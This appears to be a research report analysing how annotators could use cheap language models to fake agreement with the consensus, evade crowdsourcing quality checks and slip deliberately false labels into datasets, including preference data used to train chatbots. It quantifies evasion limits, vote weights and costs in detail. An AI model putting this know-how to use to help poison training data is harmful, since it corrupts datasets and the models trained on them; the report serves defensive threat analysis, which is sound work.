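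Gold questions don't depend on agreement among annotators, so an attacker who knows the consensus could still fail them. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that annotators can work out which questions are gold if enough of them cooperate. A requester has only a small stock of gold questions and shows them to many people, so they come up more often than ordinary items. Annotators who pool records of what they have seen can spot the repeats and learn which questions to answer carefully, but this doesn't give them the answers.

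The researchers simulated this with the logs of two real jobs on political texts. They assumed that every annotator took part, answered the suspected gold questions as carefully as before and clicked through the rest. Average accuracy on the gold questions stayed above the requester's 70% minimum. In the larger job, with 76,183 judgments, the time per page fell to about half. In the smaller one, it fell to a fifth when gold questions were scarce or each item needed few judgments.

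The attack depends on how many annotators cooperate. A lone attacker can't do it at all, and Checco and colleagues estimate that it would save negligible time if only 10% of annotators shared what they see. The requester can respond by adding gold questions, but raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% in the example would have added 54% to the cost of the crowd's work.

The paper also includes an experiment in which 244 annotators from 46 countries classified customer reviews. For some of them, a browser tool marked the gold questions. Those who saw every gold question marked did not slack off on the others, and their accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for annotators without the tool. When the tool missed a third of the gold questions and was unsure of another third, the results were no different from those without it. The participants knew that the requester had supplied the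 tool, which probably encouraged good behavior, and none of them had any reason to sabotage the data. We can therefore learn from the experiment how ordinary annotators behave under less pressure, but very little about attackers.

A selective attacker needs to recognize gold questions only among the target items, because a correct answer to any other item passes the check whether or not the attacker knew it was a test.

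### Right answers instead of other people's labels

Tahmasebian and colleagues sort attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the aggregation method and everyone else's answers, gray-box attackers know some of this, and black-box attackers know only the items they have to label. They doubt that white-box attacks are a realistic threat to crowdsourcing. They also tested a simple black-box attack in which the attacker answers the target items falsely and all the others truthfully.

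They ran this on the product pairs, with 20% of items as targets, and on a set of tweets with 20 labels each, with 10% as targets. As they added attackers, overall accuracy generally went up because most of the attackers' labels were correct, but accuracy on the target items went down. A requester who measured only overall quality would have concluded that the new annotators were an improvement.

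The Dawid-Skene model was among the best methods against attackers who lied indiscriminately, but among the worst against this attack. It keeps one set of accuracies per annotator for the whole job, so it cannot represent someone who is honest on most items and lies on a chosen few. A method based on a neural network did better, as did a version of majority voting that penalizes annotators when few others agree with them on a disputed item.

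The attack was harder when each item had more honest labels. The Dawid-Skene estimates also recovered when the share of target items grew large enough, because the attackers then lied often enough to be detected.

Here the attacker needs to know the correct label of every item that isn't a target, but doesn't need eavesdropping, stolen passwords or accomplices to spot gold questions. The simulation gave the attackers these labels, so they were right on all of those items, while the honest annotators in the same datasets were right about 80% of the time. A person would have to read the items to match that record. Someone who targets one item in ten would have to label nine items properly for each false label, and would probably still make honest mistakes.

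The consensus was therefore the hard thing for an attacker to learn, whether by stealing it or working it out. A language model might substitute for this knowledge because it can label an item in seconds without seeing anyone else's answer. But the strongest attackers, those of Miao and colleagues, also knew how divided the honest annotators were on each item, which a single label from a model doesn't reveal. A selective attacker can build a reputation without the vote counts, but may then waste false labels on target items that the honest annotators agree about.

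### Has anyone tested the whole attack?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which attackers use a language model to produce their camouflage labels, build up a reliability score and then get false labels accepted on target items. The closest recent work is on related problems. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who flips labels in a finished set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and so never has to earn trust. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* studies annotators who use models for multiple-choice labels, but they do it to save effort.

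The evidence that this attack could work comes from separate studies. In simulations, reliability weighting gives extra influence to annotators who agree with the others on most items and lie on a few. Platform records and surveys show that some annotators already use chatbots for their answers. Other experiments have measured how often a model's answer matches the majority's.

Testing each step of an attack separately can miss what happens when the steps are combined. The attackers in Tahmasebian and colleagues' simulation had perfect answers, but a model makes mistakes, and how much these lower an attacker's score depends on whether honest annotators make the same ones. A researcher could test this fairly easily by repeating the simulation with a model's answers. The simulated attackers also faced no entry exam, minimum time per task or human reviewer.

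## How well can a language model predict the majority's answer?

On clear items with written labeling rules, a language model gives the majority's answer about nine times in ten, roughly as often as a competent person does. On items that divide people, with two possible labels, it gives the majority's answer about two times in three. Results for questions of preference vary more, partly because the tasks differ and partly because researchers have compared models with different things.

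### The right comparison

A model's equivalent of a simple reliability score is how often its answer matches the majority's. The right benchmark is how often one person matches the majority of the others. Researchers sometimes use the agreement between two individuals instead, which is lower because a single person makes more mistakes than a majority does. This makes the model look better compared with people than it is.

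Suppose there are two possible labels, every annotator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of items. The majority of five such annotators is right 94.2% of the time, so a sixth agrees with it on 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.058 = 76.5% of items. The same arithmetic gives the other rows:

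| Who | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator, right 80% of the time | one other annotator | 68.0% |
| Annotator, right 80% of the time | the majority of five others | 76.5% |
| Annotator, right 80% of the time | the majority of three, counting their own vote | 84.0% |
| Model, right 70% of the time | the majority of five annotators | 67.7% |

The model in the last row is clearly worse than the annotators, but it agrees with their majority about as often as they agree with each other. Anyone who compared those two numbers would wrongly conclude that the model had reached human level. The third row shows the opposite mistake, which is to count annotators' own votes in the majority they are compared with. This raises their agreement and makes the model look worse by comparison.

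### Fourteen political science tasks

The idea that models can rival paid annotators became popular in 2023, when Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* that an early model matched human reference labels more often than crowd workers did. That comparison treats the reference labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean dropped this assumption in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* and asked whether models agree with people as much as people agree with each other.

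The researchers took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text concerns taxes or uses moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random for each question. Thirteen models (released between May 2024 and April 2026) and three human coders labelled the texts using the same written instructions, called a codebook. The coders were the researchers themselves, PhD students trained in political science. They did no practice round and did not discuss hard cases, so a team trained on each task would probably have agreed more.

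The coders' agreement ranged from an alpha of 0.87 on whether a text was negative campaigning to −0.02 on whether it used emotive rhetoric, so the researchers split the tasks into seven with an alpha above 0.4 and seven below. They also set aside one coder at a time and counted a text as clear if the other two gave it the same label, and as contested if they didn't. They then checked how often the models matched the coder they had set aside.

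| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and coders, leaving out the oldest model | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |
| Match between models and the set-aside coder on clear texts | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Match between models and the set-aside coder on contested texts | 0.66 | 0.65 |

The first two rows are comparable because both measure agreement between individuals. On the more reliable tasks, the best models agreed with the coders as well as the coders agreed with each other, and the other models agreed somewhat less. Model size made little difference, and models that anyone can download did about as well as the leading commercial ones. Only the oldest model, Mistral 7B, was clearly worse.

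On the less reliable tasks, the models seem to agree with people more than people agree with each other. Part of this may be an artifact of how Nakamura and colleagues sorted the tasks. They used the coders' own agreement on only 100 texts, so a task was more likely to be classed as less reliable if its coders happened to agree less than usual on those texts.

### Clear and contested texts

The last two rows of the table are more informative about predicting a majority. With only two labels, whenever two coders disagree, the third coder's label is the majority label. The 0.66 is therefore also the rate at which the models chose the majority label on texts the coders disagreed about, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

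On clear texts, the set-aside coder sometimes disagrees with the other two, and a model that agrees with those two is then counted as wrong. We can roughly correct for this because the coders' agreement in each task shows how often they split. In the more reliable tasks, the models gave the label that the other two coders shared about 91% of the time, and the set-aside coder gave it about 92% of the time. However, the majority here is only two people, and a larger panel might show a clearer difference between the model and the person.

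In four of the 14 tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", so an annotator could match the consensus on most items in those tasks without a model by always answering "no".

The models also disagreed with each other mostly where people did. For each text, the researchers computed 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the coders were unanimous and 0.250 (about an 11-to-2 division among the models) where they split. In the less reliable tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. Most models were also more likely to change their answers after small changes to the instructions on texts that divided the coders.

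Nakamura and colleagues suggest using disagreement among models to choose texts for human review. That disagreement could also give a selective attacker a rough idea of how divided the honest annotators are, which attackers in earlier simulations knew only because they could see everyone's labels. But model disagreement reflects human disagreement only on average over many texts, and models can be unanimous about a text that divides people.

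### Models and crowd workers

The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, gave each one 20 texts from a single task and disabled copying and pasting. Half of the texts were the ones the models agreed on most, and half were the ones they agreed on least. The workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did on both the more and the less reliable tasks. Like the models, the workers disagreed with each other more on contested texts. By the same measure, their disagreement was 0.14 higher on texts that divided the models and 0.10 higher on texts that divided the coders.

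The experiment compares both groups with three PhD students, so it doesn't measure how well a model predicts the majority of a crowd. It suggests, though, that a model can be more accurate than the typical worker. Suppose five workers are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 83.7% of the time, and a sixth worker agrees with the majority on 63.5% of items. A model that is right 85% of the time agrees with it on 73.6%. On these assumptions, an annotator who submitted the model's answers would get a higher reliability score than the honest workers.

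### Which of two answers is better?

The evidence is more mixed for the preference judgments used to train chatbots, which often lack the fairly definite answer that yes-or-no questions with a codebook usually have.

An early result favored the models. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, sampled 300 prompts, each with two machine-written answers in Chinese, and asked three PhD students to choose the better answer. The students agreed with each other on 77–80% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the three students on 79%, 84% and 89%, which again compares it with individuals rather than with their majority. Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, agreed with each other on 90–96% of the pairs, generally more often than they agreed with the students.

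Persuasiveness is harder to agree on. Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, showed 288 Prolific participants pairs of machine-written arguments for banning single-use plastics and made them choose the more persuasive one in each pair. Each participant judged ten of the 50 pairs, so each pair received about 58 votes. GPT-5-mini agreed with the majority on 72.0% of the pairs, while two participants agreed with each other only 56.0% of the time.

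The 16-point gap overstates the model's lead, but we can estimate a fairer figure from the same numbers. If a share m of the participants takes the majority's side on a pair, two participants agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which equals 0.56 when m is about 0.67. If some pairs divided people more evenly than others, the average m was lower. One participant therefore matched the majority at most about 67% of the time, and the model's lead shrinks to perhaps five points or a little more. With 50 pairs, five points is two or three pairs, which could easily be chance.

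### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) gives a formal procedure for comparing a model fairly with human annotators. The tester leaves out each annotator in turn and measures how well that person's answers and the model's answers each align with those of the remaining annotators. The test reports an advantage probability, which is how often the model does at least as well as the person it would replace. Bamberger and colleagues ran the test on their persuasiveness data and got an advantage probability of 0.841.

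This sounds like a large advantage, but "at least as well" includes every case in which the model and the person chose the same argument. If the tester compares them one pair at a time, the model loses only when the person sided with the majority and the model did not. We can work out how others would have scored in the model's place:

- Another participant would have scored about 0.78. Two participants disagree 44% of the time, and the left-out person is the one on the majority's side in half of those cases, so the replacement loses 22% of comparisons.
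- Someone tossing a coin would have scored at least 0.66, because the coin opposes the majority half of the time and the left-out person sides with it at most 67% of the time.

The model was therefore somewhat better than a typical participant at predicting the others, and the right baseline for its result is 0.78, not 0.5. It lost 15.9% of comparisons, all on the 28% of pairs where it opposed the majority. The majority on those pairs must have included only about 57% of the participants (15.9 ÷ 28), which suggests that the model mostly failed where people were almost evenly divided.

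### When annotators can answer "tie"

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, trained a chatbot to practice conversations with people who have dementia. Ten annotators, six caregivers and four experts in the field, compared its dialogues with those of other chatbots. Each of 400 pairs received three votes, and annotators could call a tie. Claude Opus 4.7 scored every dialogue against checklists adapted from clinical assessments, and the researchers turned the difference between two scores into a preference, or a tie if the difference was small.

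The model's preference matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs. Song and colleagues report a kappa of 0.64 between the model and the majority and 0.52 among the annotators, a comparison that again makes the model look better than it should. They also chose the cut-off for a tie using the same human votes they tested the model on. This probably didn't help the model much, since other cut-offs changed its kappa by less than 0.03.

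The model and the majority differed on 75 pairs. On 51 of these, the majority called a tie while the model predicted a small difference. The model predicted the opposite winner on only the other 24, or 6% of all pairs.

The least favorable result comes from *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which placed the same advertisement at four different points in each answer from 258 chatbot conversations. Annotators compared the placements in pairs on six questions, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall, and could again answer "tie". One version of the experiment labeled the advertisement "Sponsored" and the other did not.

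The researchers asked eight leading models the same questions. The best single model gave the human answer 48.1% of the time with the label and 50.3% without it. A majority vote of all eight did about the same, at 47.9% and 50.4%. Random guessing among three options would give 33%.

These figures are not comparable with the 72.0% and 81.3%, because the models predicted one person's answer rather than a majority's. Only one annotator answered each question, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. In the persuasiveness study, even always predicting the majority's choice would have matched a single participant at most 67% of the time. Advertising must have a similar ceiling, and 50% may be closer to it than it looks.

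The models nonetheless missed something that people shared. Ai and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the human answers, and it reached 50.5% and 55.8% on new conversations, beating all eight of the larger models. One reason is that people preferred an advertisement at the end of the answer if it was marked as sponsored and late in the body if it was not, while seven of the eight models preferred the end in both cases. Voting cancels out only the mistakes that models make independently, so it would not correct a preference that nearly all of them share.

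The models also answered inconsistently when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. They failed to give the corresponding answer 31% of the time on average, and the most stable model failed 24% of the time. Jin and colleagues had reduced this problem by having their models judge every pair in both orders and averaging the scores.

Ties were difficult to predict here too. Ai and colleagues told the models to answer "tie" when unsure, but GPT-5.4 recognized fewer than 4% of the ties people declared. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when the advertisement had no label, but recognized only 38%. It also answered "tie" on 91% of the questions about which version was more helpful, and was 36% accurate on them.

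### What makes a majority easy to predict

Clear instructions help. In one task, Nakamura and colleagues asked coders whether a text concerned the domestic politics of an adversary, and the coders' alpha was only about 0.27. The researchers then rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, rules about what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. When the coders labelled the same texts again, alpha rose to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders, though two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

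This was a single task, and the coders may have agreed more because they had written the new rules and already seen the texts. The models had no memory of the first round, so their improvement must have come from the instructions. This is a problem for requesters, because the clearer rules they write to help honest annotators agree also make the consensus easier for a model to predict.

Shared norms matter where rules leave room for judgment. The caregivers and experts in Song and colleagues' study agreed well when one chatbot was much weaker than the other (a kappa of 0.78 for comparisons with an untrained small model), but less when both were good (0.43 for comparisons with GPT-5.4). Their written comments show that some cared more about natural conversation and others about calming the patient and making progress with care. A model could account for both considerations perfectly and still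 fail to predict which one two of the three annotators would put first.

Questions of taste are the hardest to predict, because the majority answer depends partly on which annotators happen to be asked. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators prefer one joke to another, and a requester asks five of them. The majority of the five will prefer that joke only 68% of the time, so even a model that knew the population's preferences perfectly would be wrong about the panel on 32% of such items. If 80% prefer the joke, the panel's majority will prefer it 94% of the time. A requester can raise these limits on accuracy by asking more annotators, but not by using a better model.

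Similarly, in the advertising study, when the "Sponsored" label was absent, the eight models averaged 58% at predicting which advertisement was easier to notice, but only 43% at predicting which one the annotator would be more likely to click. This may be because clicking depends on what the reader wants as well as on where the advertisement is, which largely determines whether it is noticed.

When people disagree this much, honest annotators also get poor reliability scores. On the emotive rhetoric task, the coders' agreement was no better than chance, so there was no stable consensus for a model or a fourth coder to match. A low score on such a task is therefore little help in judging whether someone copied a model. The advertising result is different because people shared a preference that the models lacked, so an annotator who relied on those models would have stood out somewhat from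 the group.

Group identity probably matters in the same way as taste, although none of these experiments was designed to measure it. If two political camps read the same remark differently, the majority label depends on how many people from each camp the requester happened to recruit for that item. A model that gives the larger camp's answer for every panel will match the majority label when that camp has the most members on the panel and miss it when the smaller camp does. If a requester collected separate labels from each camp, the model's single answer could match only one of them on items where the camps differ.

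## How much corruption can model-supplied agreement hide, and at what cost?

Suppose a requester removes every annotator who matches the consensus on less than 70% of items. A selective attacker whose camouflage labels match it 85% of the time can falsify up to 17.6% of their labels and keep working. If several people label each item, far fewer of those false labels will be accepted, and most of the accepted ones will be on items honest annotators already disagree on. With a small model, the camouflage costs well under 1% of what the annotator earns for it. These calculations are our own, and their inputs are assumptions except where we name a source.

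### What an agreement cut-off allows

Say an attacker gives false labels on a share f of items and camouflage labels on the rest. If camouflage labels match the consensus at rate a and false labels match it at rate d, the attacker's overall agreement is

(1 − f) × a + f × d

Each false label given in place of a camouflage label costs the attacker a − d of agreement on average. The attacker starts with a margin of a − t over the requester's cut-off t. Dividing the margin by the cost gives the largest share of false labels that still passes:

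f = (a − t) / (a − d)

If false labels never match the consensus, d is 0. With a cut-off of 0.70, a = 0.85 then allows 0.15 / 0.85 = 17.6%, and a = 0.75 allows 0.05 / 0.75 = 6.7%. The limits for other values are:

| Cut-off t | a = 0.75 | a = 0.80 | a = 0.85 | a = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.7% | 12.5% | 17.6% | 22.2% |
| 0.75 | 0% | 6.3% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | fails the cut-off | 0% | 5.9% | 11.1% |

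A stricter cut-off helps, but honest annotators have to pass it too. An annotator who is right 80% of the time matches the majority of five similar people on 76.5% of items. A cut-off of 0.80 would remove that person and still let an attacker with a = 0.90 falsify one label in nine. The requester's difficulty therefore depends on whether a model matches the consensus more often than honest people do. Models match it about nine times in ten on clear items and about two times in three on divisive ones.

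The formula gives long-run averages, but scores from a few items are noisy. If the requester scores 50 items, an honest annotator whose true rate is 76.5% falls below 70% about one time in ten, while an attacker exactly at the limit has a slightly better than even chance of passing. With 500 items, the honest annotator almost never fails.

Setting d to 0 is reasonable for clear items but not for contested ones. Suppose 40% of honest annotators would choose the false label. A majority of five honest annotators would then choose it 32% of the time, so d is 0.32 and the limit at a = 0.85 rises from 17.6% to 28.3%. The cut-off is therefore weakest on contested items, where a false label is most likely to be accepted.

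The amount of corruption a model can hide also depends on how common each label is. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* studied German TikTok comments and found that GPT-5.2 matched the crowd's majority on 84.4% of the 1,200 comments that several people had labelled. That would allow 17.1% false labels at a cut-off of 0.70. But the majority called only 21.7% of those comments anti-immigrant, so someone who always answered "not anti-immigrant" would have matched it 78.3% of the time. That would allow 10.6% false labels at the same cut-off, without any model. When GPT-5.2 answered one broad question instead of the two narrower ones given to the crowd, it matched the majority on 77.3%, slightly worse than always answering "not anti-immigrant".

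A chance-corrected agreement measure exposes an annotator who always gives the same answer, but not one who copies a model that can tell the two kinds of comment apart.

### When two attackers outvote two honest annotators

Reliability weighting can give an attacker more weight than an honest annotator. Suppose an attacker with a = 0.85 falsifies a tenth of their items and never matches the consensus on those. Their measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the logarithmic formula gives them a weight of ln(0.765/0.235) = 1.18, compared with 1.10 for an honest annotator who is right 75% of the time.

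Suppose two such attackers and two honest annotators label the same target item, and the attackers give the same false label. A plain vote is tied, but under reliability weighting the false label wins by 2.36 to 2.20.

The margin is small, corresponding to a 54% probability that the false label is right. A requester who looks at the probabilities would see that the item is almost undecided and could order another label, but one who keeps only the winning labels would see nothing unusual.

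Winning items they falsify also raises the attackers' scores, as in Miao and colleagues' attack. If they won every such item, their measured accuracy would rise to 0.865 and their weight to 1.86. Two attackers would then outvote two honest annotators, and their label would have an apparent probability of 82%. They would also outvote three honest annotators, with a total weight of 3.71 against 3.30.

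Attackers have this advantage only if they rarely lie and the model matches the consensus more often than honest annotators do. With a = 0.75, an attacker who falsifies a tenth of their items has an accuracy of 0.675 and a weight of 0.73, so two honest annotators outweigh two such attackers by 2.20 to 1.46. Even with a = 0.85, an attacker who falsifies more than 11.8% of items has less weight than an honest annotator. But one who falsifies only 1% of items has a weight of 1.67, and two such attackers outweigh three honest annotators by 3.34 to 3.30. Attackers therefore have the most influence on each target when they have few targets.

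The example makes several simplifying assumptions:

- There are two possible labels, and each annotator has a single accuracy.
- The requester has enough labels to estimate those accuracies well.
- Honest annotators are all equally good, and their mistakes are unrelated.
- Attackers recognize the same target items and want the same false label.

If honest annotators vary in skill, the best of them will outweigh the attackers.

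*Confident in the Crowd* (2021) simulated less subtle sabotage by adding up to 40 saboteurs to a pool of 40 normal workers and five experts. Weighted majority voting became less accurate than plain majority voting once saboteurs made up about 30% of the pool. Two probabilistic methods kept their accuracy up to about 35%, though their results varied more from run to run. The experiment changed the number of saboteurs but not how well they disguised themselves, so it doesn't show how many camouflaged attackers these methods could withstand.

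### How often attackers label the same item

The two-against-two example assumes that two attackers happen to get the same target item. If the requester assigns items at random, this is uncommon. With five labels per item and attackers supplying 10% of all labels, the chances are:

| Attackers among the five annotators | Share of items |
|---|---|
| None | 59.0% |
| One | 32.8% |
| Two | 7.3% |
| Three or more | 0.9% |

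Attackers are a majority of the annotators on less than 1% of items. On the rest, they need honest annotators to make the same mistake. The next table shows how often a plain majority vote accepts the false label on a target item when every attacker assigned to the item gives that label.

| Honest annotators who choose the false label anyway | False label accepted, no attackers | False label accepted, 10% attackers |
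|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 25% | 10.4% | 19.8% |
| 40% | 31.7% | 42.5% |

On clear items (the first row), the attack fails about 95% of the time. On contested items, the false label often wins, but it would often have won without attackers. The attackers add four to eleven percentage points to its chance of winning.

Reliability weighting changes little here. Attackers have a weight of 1.18 and honest annotators 1.10, so any three votes beat any two, as in a plain vote. When 25% of honest annotators choose the false label anyway, that label is accepted 39% of the time when an attacker submits it. This raises the attacker's measured accuracy from 0.765 to 0.80 and their weight to 1.41, but two attackers still lose to three honest annotators.

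The protection weakens quickly as the share of attackers grows. If they supply 20% of the labels instead of 10%, 5.8% of items get three or more attacker labels, nearly seven times as many. Buying fewer labels per item has a similar effect. With three labels per item and 10% attackers, 2.8% of items get two or more attacker labels, which is a majority.

The figures above apply only if items are assigned at random. If attackers can choose their items, as Chen and colleagues assumed, a handful of them can all label the same targets. A requester can prevent this by assigning the items. In the TikTok study, the researchers rotated the items that needed three labels through all 20 possible trios of their six annotators.

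In theory, a requester can tolerate far more attackers than a simple vote allows. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) considers adversaries who, like an attacker relying on a model, see the items but not the honest annotators' answers. With M annotators and K possible labels, its method can in principle tolerate up to M − K² adversaries, or 46 of 50 annotators when there are two labels. The practical number depends on what else the requester knows, and the method needs honest annotators whose behavior fits the Dawid-Skene model.

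### Contested topics in a small team

Many projects have too few annotators for these percentages to be a good guide. The TikTok study had six, so a single attacker would have been a sixth of the workforce. That attacker would have had no accomplice, but on comments with three labels their vote would have decided the result whenever the other two annotators disagreed.

In the study, any two annotators agreed on 80.0% of the comments that several people had labelled, so a third would have the deciding vote on about 20%. This share varies widely by topic. On clear-cut topics, such as support for the far-right AfD party, two annotators agreed on 91–95% of comments, leaving 5–9% for a third to decide. On contested topics, such as violent crime, border control and asylum, they agreed on only 56–69%, leaving 31–44%. The contested topics had only 10 to 20 comments each, so those figures are rough.

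An attacker who cared about one contested topic could therefore decide the labels of about a third of its comments while agreeing with everyone on other topics. But this pattern doesn't prove an attack. One of the six annotators labelled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the other five labelled 18–33% of them that way. On clear-cut topics, this annotator was within a few percentage points of the others. The researchers treat this as an honest difference in strictness, and nothing suggests otherwise.

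### One label per item

If only one person labels each item, every false label goes into the data because no other annotator can outvote it. Preference judgments used to train chatbots are commonly collected this way. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four judgments for each pair of answers, but sampled one of the four at random to imitate typical data collection for RLHF. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one preference dataset in which most comparisons had a single annotator and another in which three to five people judged each pair. In the TikTok study, 3,800 of the 5,000 comments had one label each, and these served as the human training data.

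The limit on f now matters more, because it restricts how many false labels an attacker can submit in total. If attackers supply 10% of the labels and each falsifies the maximum 17.6% of theirs, then 1.8% of the dataset is deliberately false. If one of the six TikTok annotators had been an attacker at the 17.1% limit, about 108 of the 3,800 training labels (2.8%) would have been deliberately false.

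The limit does little to protect a narrow target. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, of which 100 concern the attackers' chosen topic, and the attackers again supply 10% of the labels. Random assignment gives them about ten of the 100. Those ten are only 1% of their labels, so no realistic cut-off will catch them if they falsify all ten. Random assignment does restrict the damage, because attackers who supply a tenth of the labels can corrupt only about a tenth of the labels on any topic.

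This looks modest next to the existing errors, since Liu and colleagues cite studies that found noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. But careless mistakes go in both directions and partly cancel out, while the attackers' labels on a topic would all favor the same side.

The limit also depends on how the requester measures agreement. An item with only one label can't be checked for agreement between annotators, so requesters need some overlap or some gold questions. In the TikTok study's main round, each annotator labelled about 475 comments that two others also labelled and about 633 that nobody else did. Measuring agreement on the first group limits corruption of the second only if annotators can't tell the two groups apart. If the requester scores people only during an entry test, the limit doesn't apply to their work afterwards.

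A requester can also check some items personally. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) studied a requester who has workers rate items and wants to select nearly all the good ones, with only a small share of bad ones in the selection. They proved that this is possible even if many workers are adversaries who behave arbitrarily, and that the number of items the requester must check doesn't grow with the size of the dataset.

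Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of checks the manager makes grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated share of bad items, and the number of ratings each worker gives grows with 1/(α³ε⁴), where α is the share of reliable workers. Halving ε requires four times as many checks and sixteen times as many ratings per worker, while halving α requires eight times as many ratings per worker. Workers in this scheme all rate from one pool of items, so a requester who buys a single label per item would have to pay many more workers to label each item.

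### What the camouflage costs

Developers charge for models by the token, a piece of text that is usually shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. The leading models cost far more, at $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra.

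In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 used about 8.1 million input tokens and 2.1 million output tokens to label 25,974 comments, or roughly 312 and 81 per comment. The input included the human annotators' full guidelines. The first three rows of the table apply current prices to those amounts.

| Source of the labels | Cost or pay per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.07 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $5.73 |
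| GPT-6 Astra | $7.16 |
| People, simple items on a Chinese platform | $15 |
| People, TikTok comments | $38 |
| People, a demanding grammar task | $410 |

The $15 comes from *CrowdAgent* (2025), which reports a price of $0.015 per simple item on NetEase's Youling platform. The $410 comes from Hartmann's *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), in which annotators earned £15 an hour for deciding whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant one person, a group or nobody in particular.

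The $38 is what annotators received per 1,000 labels, about $0.038 each, after the platform's fee. The TikTok study reports $0.083 per human label, or $83 per 1,000, which is the total bill of $416 divided by 5,000 comments. Many comments had several labels, and the annotators gave 8,150 in all, so the requester paid about $0.051 per label.

On these figures, an annotator who copied a small model's labels would spend seven cents to earn $38. If they falsified a tenth of the labels, the requester would pay for those too, so the attacker would make money while hiding. An attacker who read the comments instead of using a model, and falsified the same tenth, would earn the same $38 for a little over three hours of work, at the study's rate of £9 an hour. Using the model saves those hours, apart from the time it takes to enter the answers.

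A model's label could cost more if its developer divides text into more tokens or if the model reasons at length before answering. If the output were ten times longer, 1,000 labels would cost $0.44 with the small models but about $35 with Claude Fable 5.2, nearly all of the annotator's pay.

Long items are also more expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) budgeted about 10,000 tokens per example and estimated $0.36 for a label from GPT-5.2 Pro, compared with £0.41 for three labels from crowd workers, including platform fees. The model estimate implies about 9,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At current prices, those tokens would cost about $0.11 with Claude Fable 5.2 and $0.0014 with Claude Haiku 5.5. One crowd label in that study cost about $0.18, so the leading model would use up about 60% of what the requester pays for the label, and the small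 one less than 1%.

The comparison therefore depends on whether a small model is good enough. In Hartmann's grammar task it was. Claude Haiku 5.5 with web search matched the expert's answers on 90.8% of items, compared with 94.5% for the best model, 86.2% for the majority vote of 48 people with some background in English or linguistics, and about 69% for individual crowd workers. (Searching the web adds $10 per 1,000 searches at Anthropic's prices, which is far more than the model itself but still small beside $410.)

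These rates measure agreement with an expert, but an attacker needs to agree with the other annotators. If the model was right on 90.8% of items and the majority on 86.2%, they could have agreed with each other on anything from 77.0% to 95.4%, depending on how many of their mistakes fell on the same items. At a cut-off of 0.70, the limit on false labels would be between 9.1% and 26.6%. A requester therefore can't tell from a high benchmark score how much an agreement check would miss.

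### What remains expensive

Attackers can now generate camouflage labels cheaply, but accounts are still expensive because each one has to be admitted and then avoid removal. The dataset that *ResponseRank* used had 227 annotators, so attackers would need about 23 accounts doing an average amount of work to supply 10% of its labels. The TikTok researchers recruited eight people and kept six. They excluded one for failing attention checks and another who passed them but agreed poorly with the others on whether comments were hostile. A model that predicted the others' labels might have helped the second person avoid exclusion.

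Requesters also discard a lot of work. Hartmann's labels cost $40.98 per 100 but $93.33 per 100 usable labels, which implies that more than half were unusable. An attacker whose account is filtered out may still get paid but has no effect on the data.

Identity checks make accounts harder to get by tying each one to a real person. Without them, one person could use a model to run many accounts, because the model does the work that used to limit how much a person could label. With effective checks, 23 accounts need 23 people willing to take part or lend their names. None of these studies puts a price on such a check, so we can't say how much it adds to the cost of an account.

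Companies often buy preference data through vendors, which adds another barrier for attackers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes professional workforces and a smaller contract of about $500,000, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches because of quality problems, so an attacker would have to get hired and still be working when the useful data came in. But attackers who supplied a tenth of the labels would also collect about a tenth of what the vendor paid its annotators.

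Choosing which items to falsify still takes some human judgment. Lambert explains that developers prefer to have annotators judge answers from the model they are currently training, so annotators see text that nobody could have studied in advance. The attacker has to recognize a target when it appears and decide which answer would serve their purpose. A model can easily spot a target defined by its topic, such as any comment about asylum, but it can only roughly predict whether the other annotators will disagree with each other.

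## What happens to agreement checks when many annotators consult the same models?

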